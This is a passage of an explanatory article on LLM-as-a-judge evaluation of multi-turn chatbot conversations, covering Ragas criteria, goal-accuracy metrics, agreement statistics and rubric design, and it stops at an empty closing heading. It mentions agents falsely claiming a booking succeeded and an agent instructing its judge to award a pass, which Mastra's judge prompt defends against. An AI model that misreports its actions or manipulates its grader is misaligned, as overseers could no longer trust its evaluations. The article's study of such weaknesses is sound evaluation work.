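# Language models as judges of whole conversations: yes-or-no criteria, goal achievement and reliability

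## What it means for a model to grade a conversation

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of having one large language model (LLM) assess the output of another AI system. When that output is a conversation, the judge receives the finished text and a plain-language question, such as whether the assistant kept to banking matters or whether the customer got the refund. It returns a verdict, often pass or fail. Developers use model judges because human reviewers are slow and expensive. Explicit feedback from users can also be sparse and come mostly from a small group, according to production evidence from Maharaj and colleagues (2024), cited by Luo and Gao (2026) in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*. Current uses of judges include scoring training data, approving releases and ranking versions of a model (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *RankJudge*),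 so a judge's errors carry over into all of those decisions.

*Evaluating Multi-Turn Conversations*, a tutorial for the open-source evaluation library Ragas, has a short example of the task. A bank customer asks a chatbot to raise their credit limit and to explain why a $234.56 purchase at Walmart did not go through. The chatbot addresses the purchase first and says the account had insufficient funds. When the customer objects, the chatbot finds an $800 hotel hold on the account, and the customer remembers the booking. The chatbot then asks whether it can help with anything else, overlooking the credit limit request, which it handles only after the customer brings it up again.

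Every reply in this exchange looks acceptable on its own. A good clerk offers further help at the end of a call, so a reader can see the fault only by comparing that offer with the customer's opening message. The tutorial's criterion covers this fault: "Return 1 if the AI completes all Human requests fully without any rerequests", and otherwise 0. The judge returned 0 for this conversation and 1 for another in which the customer had a single request.

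The conversation has a second fault, which the tutorial does not mention. The chatbot puts the balance at $1,500 and the amount left after the hotel hold at $700. That is more than enough for a purchase of $234.56, so its explanation cannot be right. If the judge's criterion is about forgotten requests, its verdict will not reflect this error, because the verdict covers only the criterion in the prompt.

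### Grading a turn and grading a conversation

A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. Turn-level grading produces a verdict on each reply, while conversation-level grading produces one verdict on the whole exchange. Luo and Gao hold that the seriously harmful failures in business conversations span several turns: the agent asks again for information the customer has already given, contradicts an earlier commitment, or fails to notice that the customer is repeating a question because nobody has answered it. Tang and colleagues add another such failure, in which the user gives an instruction early on and the assistant stops following it several turns later.

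*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a deployed system's judge, which scored transaction agents turn by turn. The share of defects the judge caught fell as the context needed to recognise them widened from one turn to the whole session. In one case, a customer with dairy products in the cart mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would have checked the allergy against the cart first. The judge reported no safety failure, and the case was recorded under "brand voice". Turn-by-turn scoring only partly explains the miss, because the judge also had no criterion for allergens or safeguards. A conversation-level judge with the same criteria might have missed it too.

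Turn-level verdicts are still useful for showing where a conversation went wrong. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compared ways of having people rate chatbots and found that each had successes and failures. Choosing between two replies at every turn worked well for tracking how a model's performance changed during a conversation. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, takes a middle approach. It splits each dialogue into an initial query and two follow-ups and judges each part separately. The dialogue's score is the fraction of parts that succeed, and it counts as fully successful only if all three do. This scheme might well score the bank chatbot higher than the Ragas criterion does, since the customer eventually got a response on both matters and the complaint is about having to ask twice.

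### The parts of a grading set-up

The judge works from a transcript, the full record of the conversation. For an agent that acts through other software, this should include the tool calls (the requests it sent to other programs) and their results. Even a complete transcript differs from the end state, which is what is true in the world when the conversation finishes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, which a judge cannot determine from the messages alone.

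The judge also needs a standard, which is either a criterion, such as the one about repeated requests, or a goal, which is what the user came for. Some set-ups add a reference, a description of the correct outcome for the judge to compare against. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when it first solved the problem separately and its solution was added to the prompt as a reference. Customer service questions rarely have a reference as clear as a maths solution. Luo and Gao observe that whether "we ship to that address in three days" is correct depends on facts about one merchant, which the judge may not have. Their system draws all such facts from a single store with version numbers, so that two judges never grade the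 same conversation against different information.

The judge prompt combines these pieces with instructions, and its layout affects the result. Zheng and colleagues found that when they split a two-turn conversation into two prompts, the judge had trouble locating the assistant's earlier reply. Showing the complete conversation in one prompt greatly reduced the problem.

The model returns a verdict, usually with some written reasoning. hamel.dev's *Multi-Turn Chat Evals*, notes by a practitioner who advises companies on evaluation, shows why the reasoning is useful. In one example, a workplace chatbot asks a user how a collaboration with a colleague went, the user has no feedback, and the chatbot replies that this is no problem. The practitioner fails the exchange because the question came at the wrong time, the chatbot didn't try to learn why the user had nothing to offer, and the conversation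 produced nothing of value. Another reader could reasonably pass it because the chatbot accepted the user's answer without pressing for more. Written reasons at least let the two readers see that they are applying different standards.

A judge can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason, however. Tang and colleagues built pairs of conversations in which one conversation has a known flaw in one turn. They credit a judge only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw.

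### Scoring one conversation or choosing between two

That test relies on pairwise judging, in which the judge compares two conversations and picks the better one. In pointwise judging, it gives a single conversation a score or a verdict. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared, but that single scores may miss subtle differences and are likely to shift more when the judge model changes.

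Length makes pairwise judging harder for whole conversations than for single answers. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on recorded conversations between strangers, most of them longer than 25 minutes, which the participants had rated themselves. Two full conversations can exceed what a model accepts as input. Even with text transcripts, two of the four models picked whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. On pairs from opposite ends of the ratings, the best pairwise judge was right 91% of the time, and scoring each conversation separately gave the right order up to 94% of the time. Always choosing the longer transcript was right 83% of the time. On more ordinary pairs, no judge reached 70% by either method. These were small models (the largest had about 30 billion parameters) judging friendly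 talk between people, so the exact figures are probably a poor guide to how a frontier model would judge a support chat, but the problems of fitting two long transcripts into the input and choosing their order are more general.

The purpose of the grading often determines whether a model should compare two conversations or judge each one separately. A preference for one of two conversations doesn't show whether either was good, so *Beyond Consensus* (2025) uses true-or-false verdicts. A bank that wants to know what share of its customers got their problem solved, for example, needs a verdict on each conversation.

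### Origins

Researchers were grading whole dialogues by their results long before language models could judge them. In 1997 *PARADISE*, by Walker, Litman and colleagues, proposed a framework for spoken systems such as train timetable services. Each test scenario had a key, for instance an evening train from Torino to Milano leaving at 8pm, and the task succeeded to the extent that the information exchanged by the end matched the key. Two sample dialogues both matched, although one took 23 utterances and the other 10. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, still describes the framework as a widely used baseline. Open-ended chat has no such key, so researchers there depended on human raters. *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) had raters compare whole conversations because comparing single replies ignored everything that happens across turns. Model judges became common after Zheng and colleagues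 introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, in 2023. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on which of two answers was better 85% of the time, against 81% between the experts themselves, and they also documented several biases. These figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. With those included, agreement was 66%, against 63% between humans on first-turn answers. The models are now obsolete, and the experiment tested preferences between answers rather than judgments of whether a user had achieved their goal.

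### Measuring agreement with human verdicts

A developer checks a judge by having people grade a sample of conversations and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. Suppose people pass 90 of 100 conversations and fail 10, and the judge passes 88 of the 90 that people passed and 7 of the 10 that they failed.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans pass** | 88 | 2 | 90 |
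| **Humans fail** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Taking the human verdicts as correct, the 7 are false passes and the 2 are false fails. The usual measures follow from these four counts:

- Raw agreement, or accuracy, is the share of matching verdicts: (88 + 3) / 100 = 91%.
- Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of true passes that the judge passes: 88 / 90 = 97.8%.
- Specificity is the share of true failures that the judge fails: 3 / 10 = 30%.
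- Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are correct: 88 / 95 = 92.6%.
- F1 combines precision and sensitivity. It equals twice the correct passes, divided by that same number plus all the errors: 176 / (176 + 7 + 2) = 0.95. The same sum for fails gives 6 / (6 + 7 + 2) = 0.40. Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.68.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when two raters both pass nearly everything. Humans pass 90% of the conversations and the judge passes 95%. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass a conversation 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time and both would fail it 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the time, so they would agree 86% of the time. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With an observed agreement of 91%, it is (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.05 / 0.14, or about 0.36. A kappa of 0 means the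 raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they agree perfectly.

The judge's 91% in the table should not reassure developers, because a program that passed every conversation without reading it would score 90%. A developer who relies on the judge to find failures will miss seven out of ten. The judge also overestimates the chatbot's pass rate at 95%, when the true figure is 90%, though statistical corrections can partly undo this error.

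This pattern is realistic. *Beyond Consensus* describes high sensitivity with low specificity as a general tendency of model judges and calls it "agreeableness bias". *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a case with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), one small model agreed with humans on well over 80% of items but scored 0.59 on Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa. Luo and Gao's panel of judges had been in production for over a year, and each component looked acceptable on its own measures. When they first audited the whole system against independent labels, it detected failures of the agent's own ability no better than chance.

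One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common failures are. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, grades 1,000 conversations of which only 10 are failures, it passes 968 of the 990 good ones and again 7 of the 10 bad ones. Raw agreement rises to 97%, but kappa drops to 0.16. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that it becomes evident once one category makes up more than about 60% of cases. Kappas from datasets with different failure rates are therefore hard to compare.

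In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object to macro F1 for the same reason and recommend the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 64% for both versions of the example. In one of their cases, where 8.3% of responses broke a rule, one judge caught 76% of the violations and another caught 57% with fewer false alarms. The judge that caught fewer violations scored higher on accuracy, F1 and macro F1, while the other scored higher on balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, but a missed failure may matter far more to a bank than a false alarm. It seems safest to report sensitivity and specificity separately, with the counts behind them. The 30% specificity in the table is based on ten conversations, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% to 65%.

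Readers comparing studies also need to know which verdict each study counts as "positive". Many evaluations count a defect as positive, which swaps sensitivity and specificity and changes what precision measures. The judge in the table failed five conversations, three of them correctly, so its precision at finding failures is 60%.

All these measures treat the human verdicts as the standard and look at only one run of the judge. They don't establish reliability, which is whether the judge gives the same answer again, or validity, which is whether the answer measures what the developer meant. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, illustrate the difference with a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly consistent but useless. Like that thermometer, the program that passes every conversation is reliable but not valid.

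## How a yes-or-no criterion is written and applied

The criterion about repeated requests in the bank example uses AspectCritic, a Ragas tool that turns a plain-language sentence into a judge. The source code in Ragas' code reference, *Metrics*, shows what the judge model receives.

### From a sentence to a verdict

The developer supplies a name for the check, a judge model and a definition, which can be any text. AspectCritic adds the definition to the end of a fixed instruction, which opens with "Evaluate the Input based on the criterial defined" (the misspelling is in the code) and restricts the verdict to "Yes" (1) or "No" (0). The judge reads this with the whole transcript and, if the developer has one, a reference. Because the transcript marks each message as human or AI, Ragas advises developers to use the same two words in their definitions. The fixed instruction contains nothing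 about banks or good service, so the developer has to include all of that in the definition.

The model writes a short reason and then a 0 or a 1. Ragas' *Explain or debug LLM based metrics using tracing* shows a full output from a version of the tool that compares a single answer with a reference. The definition was "is the response correct compared to reference", and the question was about the global effects of the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling. The reference says that one in three women and girls of reproductive age now live in states that restrict access to abortion, and that the ruling has held back law reform in some African countries. The answer is general, mentions neither fact, and concludes that the effects will depend on what the Court decides. The judge passed it, and the reason it gave was that the answer's themes were consistent with the reference.

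This looks like a false pass, but part of the problem is that the definition is ambiguous. "Correct compared to reference" could mean that an answer must contain the main facts, or only that it must not contradict them. A developer who read only the score of 1, and not the judge's reason, would not know which meaning the judge had used.

AspectCritic also has a "strictness" setting, which is the number of times it runs the judge on the same question before taking the majority verdict. Ragas' *General Purpose Metrics* gives the example of three calls that return yes, no and yes, for a final yes. The default is a single call, and the code raises even numbers by one to prevent ties, so a strictness of 2 means three calls. Despite the name, a higher setting doesn't make the judge apply a stricter standard. Voting can reduce variation between runs, but it can't correct a mistake that the model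 makes most of the time.

Ragas has since retired AspectCritic. Version 0.3.9 replaced it with examples built on the more general DiscreteMetric (Ragas, 2025), and Ragas' *Migration from v0.3 to v0.4* lists it among the metrics that are no longer available. With DiscreteMetric, the developer writes the entire prompt and chooses the permitted answers, which are "pass" and "fail" by default. Ragas' current code reference shows no strictness setting for DiscreteMetric, so anyone who wants a majority vote apparently has to run the judge several times and count the answers. Ragas' *Aspect Critique* still recommends a strictness of 2 to 4. The new examples grade single responses. To grade a conversation, the developer has to put the transcript into the prompt and decide whether to include the tool calls.

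The new format does fix one problem, the inconsistent meaning of scores. Under AspectCritic, a 1 on the "forgetfulness" check meant that the chatbot had *not* forgotten anything, while a 1 on the "maliciousness" check meant that the text *was* malicious, so an average of the two would be meaningless. Answers such as "safe" and "unsafe" are much harder to misread.

### What the banking criteria test

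The forgetfulness criterion requires that the chatbot complete every request fully and that the customer not have to ask again. The credit-limit conversation fails the second condition and arguably the first. When the chatbot finally turns to the credit limit, it tells the customer that they qualify for an increase of up to $2,000 and recommends that they review their spending first, but it never raises the limit. A 0 could therefore mean that the chatbot forgot a request or left one unfinished. A chatbot that promptly explained why the bank could not do something might also get a 0. A developer who only wants to count forgotten requests could use a narrower rule, such as "Return 0 if the human has to repeat a request because the AI did not respond to it; otherwise, return 1."

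A second criterion is for a chatbot that sometimes gives investment advice. It returns 1 if the chatbot keeps to banking matters and avoids "financial or investment advice". Ragas applies it to two conversations. In the first, the customer from the credit-limit example then asks how to invest some spare money. The chatbot replies that it is not authorised to advise on this and offers to connect the customer with a financial adviser. In the second, a customer asks whether cryptocurrency or stocks are better for building wealth, and the chatbot compares their risks and suggests that diversification might be smart. The judge passed the first conversation and failed the second, which seems right.

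These cases are easy, but the criterion doesn't settle harder ones. It permits "general banking advice" and forbids financial advice without defining the difference, so the chatbot's suggestion that the customer review their spending before accepting more credit could count as either. The tutorial also says that the aim is a graceful transition when a customer raises a forbidden subject, but the criterion only checks whether the chatbot gave advice, so a curt refusal would pass.

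The tutorial's politeness example is less convincing. It has two criteria. The "Japanese" one requires a formal, respectful and indirect tone, and the "Mexican" one requires a warm, friendly tone that mixes informality with respect. The judge applied both to two chats in which a customer resets a forgotten PIN:

| | "Japanese" criterion | "Mexican" criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal chat** | 1 | 1 |
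| **Informal chat** | 0 | 1 |

Ragas concludes that what counts as polite in Mexico may not seem polite in Japan. The informal chat's two verdicts fit that conclusion, but both chats passed the Mexican criterion. The formal chatbot's replies, such as "Thank you. Please set a new PIN," are courteous, but it is hard to find any warmth or informality in them, so on a literal reading that chat should have failed. Perhaps the judge was lenient, or took ordinary courtesy to be enough. The example has only two chats, both in English, and no verdicts from Japanese or Mexican readers, so we can't tell which explanation is right, and it is weak evidence about either culture's idea of politeness.

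A developer can guard against this by testing each criterion on some conversations that should fail. If a criterion has only returned 1, as the Mexican one has here, nobody knows whether it can detect a failure.

### Splitting a criterion that asks for too much

The tutorial's last example checks whether a bank's chatbot uses the bank's brand voice. The judge returns 1 if the chatbot's communication is "friendly, approachable, helpful, clear, and concise". Ragas ran it on one conversation, and it returned 1. In that conversation, a customer wants a credit card with travel rewards. The chatbot says that the Travel Rewards Card earns miles for every dollar spent on flights and hotels, asks whether the customer wants to apply, and provides a link.

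If the verdict had been 0, the developer would not have known which of the five qualities was missing. The actual verdict of 1 is not very informative either, because the judge may have checked each quality or may have formed a general impression. "Friendly" and "approachable" mean nearly the same, while "helpful" and "concise" can conflict, as they do here, where the chatbot is concise partly because it doesn't say what the card costs.

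Anthropic's advice on grading with language models is to make rubrics detailed and clear, and to use several for one use case if necessary. Its example is a rule that the answer must mention "Acme Inc." in the first sentence. That rule is so exact that an ordinary program could check it without a model, which would be cheaper and would give the same result every time. Brand voice can't become that exact, but a bank could still break it into separate checks. The right-hand column gives a plain reading of the credit-card chat:

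| Original wording | Separate check | Credit-card chat |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly, approachable | The AI never blames, mocks or lectures the human. | Pass |
| Helpful | The AI responds to every request, either by meeting it or by explaining why it cannot. | Pass |
| Helpful | Before the AI invites the human to apply for a card, it states the annual fee. | Fail |
| Clear | Whenever the human has to do something, the AI names the next step. | Pass |
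| Concise | The AI does not repeat information unless the human asks for it. | Pass |

Splitting the criterion reveals a problem that the single verdict did not show, and the fix is obvious. But the first check covers less than the word "friendly" does, because a chatbot can avoid blame and mockery and still be cold. More checks could narrow the gap, though some of what a bank means by friendliness will probably remain a matter of overall impression. In that case, it is better to give friendliness its own verdict, with a few examples of chats that pass and fail, than to judge it together with four other qualities.

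A single model call can judge all the checks that a criterion is split into. Google Cloud's evaluation software has a format in which each rubric item gets its own true-or-false verdict and reasoning. A single call costs less than separate calls, but a bad impression on one item might influence the verdicts on the others.

### Reading conversations before automating

The checks in that table came from thinking about one conversation. Hamel Husain, the consultant who writes hamel.dev and whose notes inspired the Ragas tutorial, thinks that developers should find their criteria by reading many. His notes on multi-turn chats came out of a session with Windmill, a company whose assistant, Windy, collects feedback about colleagues over Slack. The team had reached a point where fixing one problem made something else worse. hamel.dev recommends the following order of work:

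1. Collect real conversations from different kinds of users, with the surrounding context.
2. Decide what each conversation was supposed to achieve and the minimum it needs for a pass.
3. Have people who know the subject mark each conversation pass or fail and write down why, then look for patterns in the failures.
4. Fix the obvious problems.
5. Build a model judge only for failures that the team understands well, and check its verdicts against the experts'.

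A longer guide, hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, recommends relying on one main expert (two at most), such as a customer service director for a support chatbot. Husain starts with about 30 examples and continues until he stops seeing new kinds of failure. The expert's written reasons should be detailed enough for a new employee to follow, because they later go into the judge's prompt as examples. The team then compares the judge with the expert and revises the prompt until they agree well enough.

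Husain gave three reasons for failing Windy's workplace chat with the user who had no feedback to give. If the problem was that Windy asked at the wrong time, the team should change when it sends its questions. A judge could detect this only with information from outside the transcript, such as when the two colleagues last worked together. The second reason, that Windy didn't find out why the user had nothing to say, is visible in the transcript and easy to turn into a criterion: "If the human says they have no feedback, the AI asks at least one question about why." The last reason, that the conversation created no value, describes the result without explaining its cause. A judge given only the word "fail" to learn from could not tell these reasons apart.

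For longer conversations, hamel.dev's *How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?* (2025) suggests judging the whole exchange first and then noting only the earliest failure, since later ones often result from it. If a shopping bot gives the wrong return policy in its fourth reply, a developer can check whether the conversation's length was the cause by asking the same question in a fresh chat. If the bot still gets the policy wrong, length was not the cause. In the credit-limit example, noting only the earliest failure, the chatbot's impossible explanation for the declined purchase, would miss the forgotten request, which is unrelated. Husain says people can start marking independent failures once they have more experience.

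Using a single expert makes the labels more consistent but hides disagreement over cases like the Windy chat. A judge built on one expert's verdicts will copy that expert's standard, whether or not the users share it.

Ragas has since built part of the final step into its library. By default, one function holds back 20% of the human-labelled examples for testing. It adds up to three similar examples from the rest to each judge prompt, then reports raw agreement and Cohen's kappa on the test portion. It doesn't report sensitivity or specificity, but it returns the individual verdicts, so a developer can count the false passes and false fails.

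### The case for binary verdicts

Husain wants these verdicts to be pass or fail rather than scores from 1 to 5. His main argument is that a binary verdict forces people to define success, whereas a reviewer can give a conversation 3 out of 5 without deciding whether it was good enough. The hamel.dev article *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) adds that reviewers tend to choose the middle of a scale when a decision is hard, and that they disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. Binary verdicts are also quicker because reviewers don't have to debate that difference.

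He also argues that yes-or-no judgments are easier to act on. A team that sees an average clarity score of 3.4 doesn't know what to do next, whereas a list of failed conversations with reasons gives it somewhere to start. Some teams object that they need to know why a conversation failed, and he replies that they can learn this from the written reasons.

His own examples suggest that the binary format clarifies the standard less than he claims. In the longer guide on hamel.dev, the expert judges whether the AI achieved the desired outcome. An assistant that cancels a flight without asking for confirmation passes because it did what the user wanted, despite what the expert calls a "critical oversight". An assistant that asks for an account number before verifying the user's identity fails because of a "critical oversight". There may be a good reason to treat the security lapse as worse, but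 the question doesn't include it, and the expert states no rule that covers both cases. The inconsistency is visible only in the written critiques, so they may do as much to clarify the standard as the binary format does.

His claim that scales need larger samples to detect a difference between two versions of a system is also debatable. Collapsing a graded measure into two categories normally discards information, which makes differences harder to detect. He could still be right if the extra grades are mostly noise, but that would need to be tested experimentally. The guide draws on his work with more than 30 companies and presents no measurements on this point.

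Teams often want a scale so that they can see gradual improvement. Husain suggests counting binary checks instead, for example by recording how many of five expected facts an answer included. This still gives a score from 0 to 5, but the individual checks show which facts were included and which were missing.

### One criterion for every conversation, or one for each

A list of expected facts is specific to one question, whereas the forgetfulness criterion can apply to any of a bank's conversations. Ragas compares the first approach to writing a personal quiz for each student and the second to giving the whole class the same quiz.

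Mastra's *Multi-turn judge scorer*, part of a toolkit for building agents, includes an example of a criterion written for one scripted conversation. The user is planning a trip to London, Paris and Tokyo, and asks about the weather in each city and whether to pack an umbrella for London. The judge returns 1 if the agent gave forecasts for all three cities and suitable packing advice. The criterion leaves little room for interpretation, but each new script needs its own. It also combines four requirements into one score, so an agent that omits Tokyo gets the same 0 as one that provides no forecasts at all.

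Mastra's judge receives much less information than AspectCritic does. It gets only the assistant's messages, without the user's turns or any tool results. Mastra warns that the judge can't assess a reply like "Yes, bring one" without the question that prompted it, and advises developers to write criteria about what the agent says. The bank's forgetfulness criterion would not work there, because the judge would never see the customer's requests. The judge also can't check whether the forecasts match what the weather service returned. Unlike AspectCritic's instruction, Mastra's marks off the transcript as untrusted data and tells the judge to ignore any instructions inside it, so that an agent can't get a pass by telling the judge to give it one.

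General criteria suit real traffic because nobody knows in advance what customers will ask. Their pass rates can mislead when the situation they describe is rare. Suppose 50 of a bank's 1,000 conversations touch on investments, and the chatbot gives forbidden advice in 20 of them. The investment criterion passes the other 980, for a pass rate of 98%. But only the 50 conversations that touch on investments could have failed, and their pass rate is 60%. DiscreteMetric allows a third answer, "not applicable", which would keep the other 950 out of the calculation.

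Averaging the scores for individual criteria causes a different problem. In the Ragas example, one rubric is used to judge whether an answer about Python is relevant, and another to judge whether a piece of code is efficient. The average score of 0.5 measures neither relevance nor efficiency.

### Combining the verdicts

Once a conversation has several verdicts, the developer may want a single result. The developer can require every check to pass. In an example from Microsoft, the judge may pass an agent's explanation only if it is accurate, is easy to understand and includes code examples. The developer can also report the share of checks passed, as with the four facts out of five. A weighted sum gives important checks more influence. The developer adds up the weights of the checks that passed and divides by the total weight.

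Suppose a bank judges chatbots by four checks, with weights in brackets: no investment advice (4), a response to every request (3), no need for the customer to ask twice (2) and no repeated information (1). One chatbot fails only the check on repeated information, and another fails only the check on investment advice.

| Rule | Repeats itself | Gives investment advice |
|---|---|---|
| All must pass | Fail | Fail |
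| Share passed | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Weighted sum | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |

Only the weighted sum distinguishes a minor annoyance from a possible breach of regulations. But it also lets good marks elsewhere make up for the breach, and someone has to choose and defend the weights. Requiring a pass on every check avoids both problems, but it fails a conversation over something as minor as a repeated sentence. The longer the list of checks, the more likely the judge also is to fail a good conversation by mistake. A sensible compromise is to require a pass on the few checks that the bank considers essential and to report the rest one by one.

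Whichever rule the developer picks, the combined result should mean the same thing for every conversation. hamel.dev describes a grader, written by Claude, for an agent that transfers phone calls. When a call needs a transfer, the agent passes only if it confirms once, transfers immediately, stays silent and avoids describing its tools aloud. When a call doesn't need a transfer, the agent passes as long as it doesn't make one. Both kinds of call count toward the same pass rate. If the second kind is easier to pass, the rate will rise whenever fewer callers need a transfer, even if the agent hasn't improved.

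## How a judge decides whether the user's goal was met

A criterion such as the one about repeated requests is the same for every conversation, but a goal depends on the user, so a judge has to establish what the goal was before deciding whether the assistant achieved it. Ragas' *Agentic or Tool use* describes two metrics for this, both called goal accuracy, only one of which uses a reference. Each returns 1 if the AI achieved the user's goal and 0 if it did not.

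### Goal accuracy with and without a reference

The judge reads the transcript, including the tool calls and their results. If the developer has written a reference outcome, the judge works out how the conversation ended and compares that with the reference. Without a reference, it infers both the user's goal and the outcome from the transcript and compares the two.

Goh's *Evaluating Agents in Real Time* reproduces the Ragas prompt for this inference. In a single response, the model fills in two fields: "user_goal", for what the user was after, and "end_state", for how the conversation turned out. The "end_state" is only a sentence the model writes after reading the transcript, so it may not match the true outcome, such as whether a restaurant has the booking.

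In the documentation's example, both versions judge the same conversation. A user asks an assistant to book a table at "the nearest best Chinese restaurant for 8:00pm". The assistant calls a search tool with the cuisine and time, and the tool returns two restaurants, Golden Dragon and Jade Palace. The user picks Golden Dragon, the booking tool confirms a table there for 8:00pm, and the assistant tells the user. The reference is "Table booked at one of the chinese restaurants at 8 pm", and both versions return 1.

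That verdict seems fair for this conversation, but it depends on fewer details than a reader might assume. The table below lists those details, and its inferred goal comes from the sample answer in Goh's copy of the prompt.

| Detail | In the reference? | In the inferred goal? | Evidence in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese restaurant | Yes | Yes | The search request |
| 8:00pm | Yes | Yes | The booking tool's result |
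| Nearest and best | No | Yes | None |
| Golden Dragon, the user's choice | No | No | The booking tool's result |
| Number of guests | No | No | None |

The search tool received no location and returned no distances or ratings, so the transcript doesn't show whether Golden Dragon is the nearest or the best. The user may have resolved this by choosing it, but had only two names to choose from. The judge without a reference passed the conversation anyway. The reference omits this requirement, so the verdict of the judge that uses it is better supported but covers less.

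The reference also omits the user's choice of restaurant, which is a more serious gap. Suppose the assistant books Jade Palace after the user has picked Golden Dragon. The booking is wrong, but it matches the reference and fits the user's opening request as well as Golden Dragon does. A judge would catch the mistake if the reference required a table "at the restaurant the user chose".

The two scores of 1 in the demonstration show that the code runs, but they are weak evidence of how the method would handle a conversation it has not seen. The prompt in Goh's copy contains one worked example, which is this same restaurant conversation with the goal and outcome already filled in. If the current version of Ragas keeps the example, the judge's prompt already contained much of the answer.

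### Three changes to the restaurant example

Suppose first that the transcript shows the booking tool returning an error and the assistant then telling the user that the table is booked. The judge will return 0, with or without a reference, if it gives more weight to the tool's message than to the assistant's, and 1 if it takes the assistant's last confident statement as the outcome. The Ragas inference prompt has no instruction about which message to rely on.

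Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, give their judge stricter instructions. If a step requires a tool and the agent's log doesn't show that tool, or the agent falsely implies that it used the tool, the judge must mark the step incomplete, however good the agent's reply sounds. These rules cover invented tool calls, but not tools that wrongly report success. Ragas' *LlamaIndex Agents* sets up its goal accuracy example with a dummy email function that returns "Successfully sent mail" and sends nothing. That is sensible in a tutorial, but in a deployed product, a tool with the same fault would mislead any judge that reads only the transcript. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't confirm a database change that the log doesn't show.

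Some judges receive even less evidence. Traceloop's *Execute agent-goal-accuracy evaluator* gives a sample input containing only the user's question, the assistant's final reply and a reference. The assistant claims to have booked a Monday flight from New York to Los Angeles, and the reference describes the same booking, so the two match even if no flight was booked.

Suppose the tools work but the user changes the goal. After seeing the two names, the user asks for an Italian restaurant at 7:00pm instead, and the assistant books one. The reference still requires a Chinese restaurant at 8:00pm, so the verdict is 0, while an assistant that ignored the user and booked Golden Dragon would get a 1. Without a reference, the judge can take the new request into account, but it has to decide whether a later request replaces an earlier one or adds to it. The word "instead" makes that easy here, but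 it is harder if no table is free at 8:00pm and the user replies, "OK, 9:30 then," because the user may be happy to eat later or may be settling for a poor substitute.

Splunk's *Agentic overview* lists a significant shift in the user's goal as a separate measure, which a developer could use to pick out conversations for a person to check. In tests, the developer can prevent such shifts by controlling the user. Chong and colleagues have a language model play the customer and instruct it not to add tasks beyond those in its summary, so the reference can't go out of date during the conversation.

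In the last variation, the assistant finds no free tables and suggests trying again later. The user writes, "No problem, thanks for your help," and leaves. The version with a reference should return 0 because no table was booked. Without a reference, the judge could wrongly infer that the user only wanted to know whether a table was available, and the polite ending makes this mistake more likely. Openlayer's *Session goal achievement*, a similar metric without a reference, counts acknowledgment by the user and the absence of repeated requests as signs of satisfaction, even though a user who gives up politely also shows both. Openlayer also requires that the assistant fully resolve the goal, so a careful judge should still fail the conversation.

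### Why the goal is hard to infer

User messages often do several things at once. *Amulet* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) examined this in four collections of conversations between people and assistants, where each conversation had at least four user messages. GPT-4o labelled every message with its dialogue acts, meaning what the message does, such as asking a question, making a request, giving feedback or thanking. The users' acts changed from one message to the next about 73% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a range of 60–70% and calls these changes of "intent".

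The 73% counts changes in the act a message performs, which can differ from changes in the user's goal. One of the paper's examples is "Okay thanks. And what are some typical forms required?", which contains positive feedback, thanks and a question. The researchers count the whole combination as the message's act. If the previous message was a plain question about the same matter, they record a change, although the user still wants the same thing. Conversely, a user who requests a Chinese restaurant and then an Italian one has made two requests, so the act may stay the same while the goal changes. The figure does show how much work a judge has to do to separate what the user wants from the user's reactions to the assistant.

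Users also leave things out. Chong and colleagues wrote two personas for their simulated customers: an expert who gives complete and precise information, and a non-expert who is told to be vague, omit key context and share details only when the agent asks for them. If the agent never asks, the missing details never appear in the transcript. A judge that infers the goal from that transcript could then pass the agent for doing the little the customer requested, even though a better agent would have asked questions. Chong and colleagues avoid this by giving the judge the customer's full task summary, which a company grading its real support chats doesn't have.

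The Ragas prompt requires the judge to read the whole conversation before stating the user's goal, so the judge may also mistake something the assistant did for something the user wanted. Suppose the user wants a table on Thursday but doesn't mention the day, and the assistant books Friday. Friday is the only day in the transcript, so the judge may well include it in the goal. The booking would then match the stated goal, and the judge would wrongly conclude that the user's goal was met.

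### Stating success in advance

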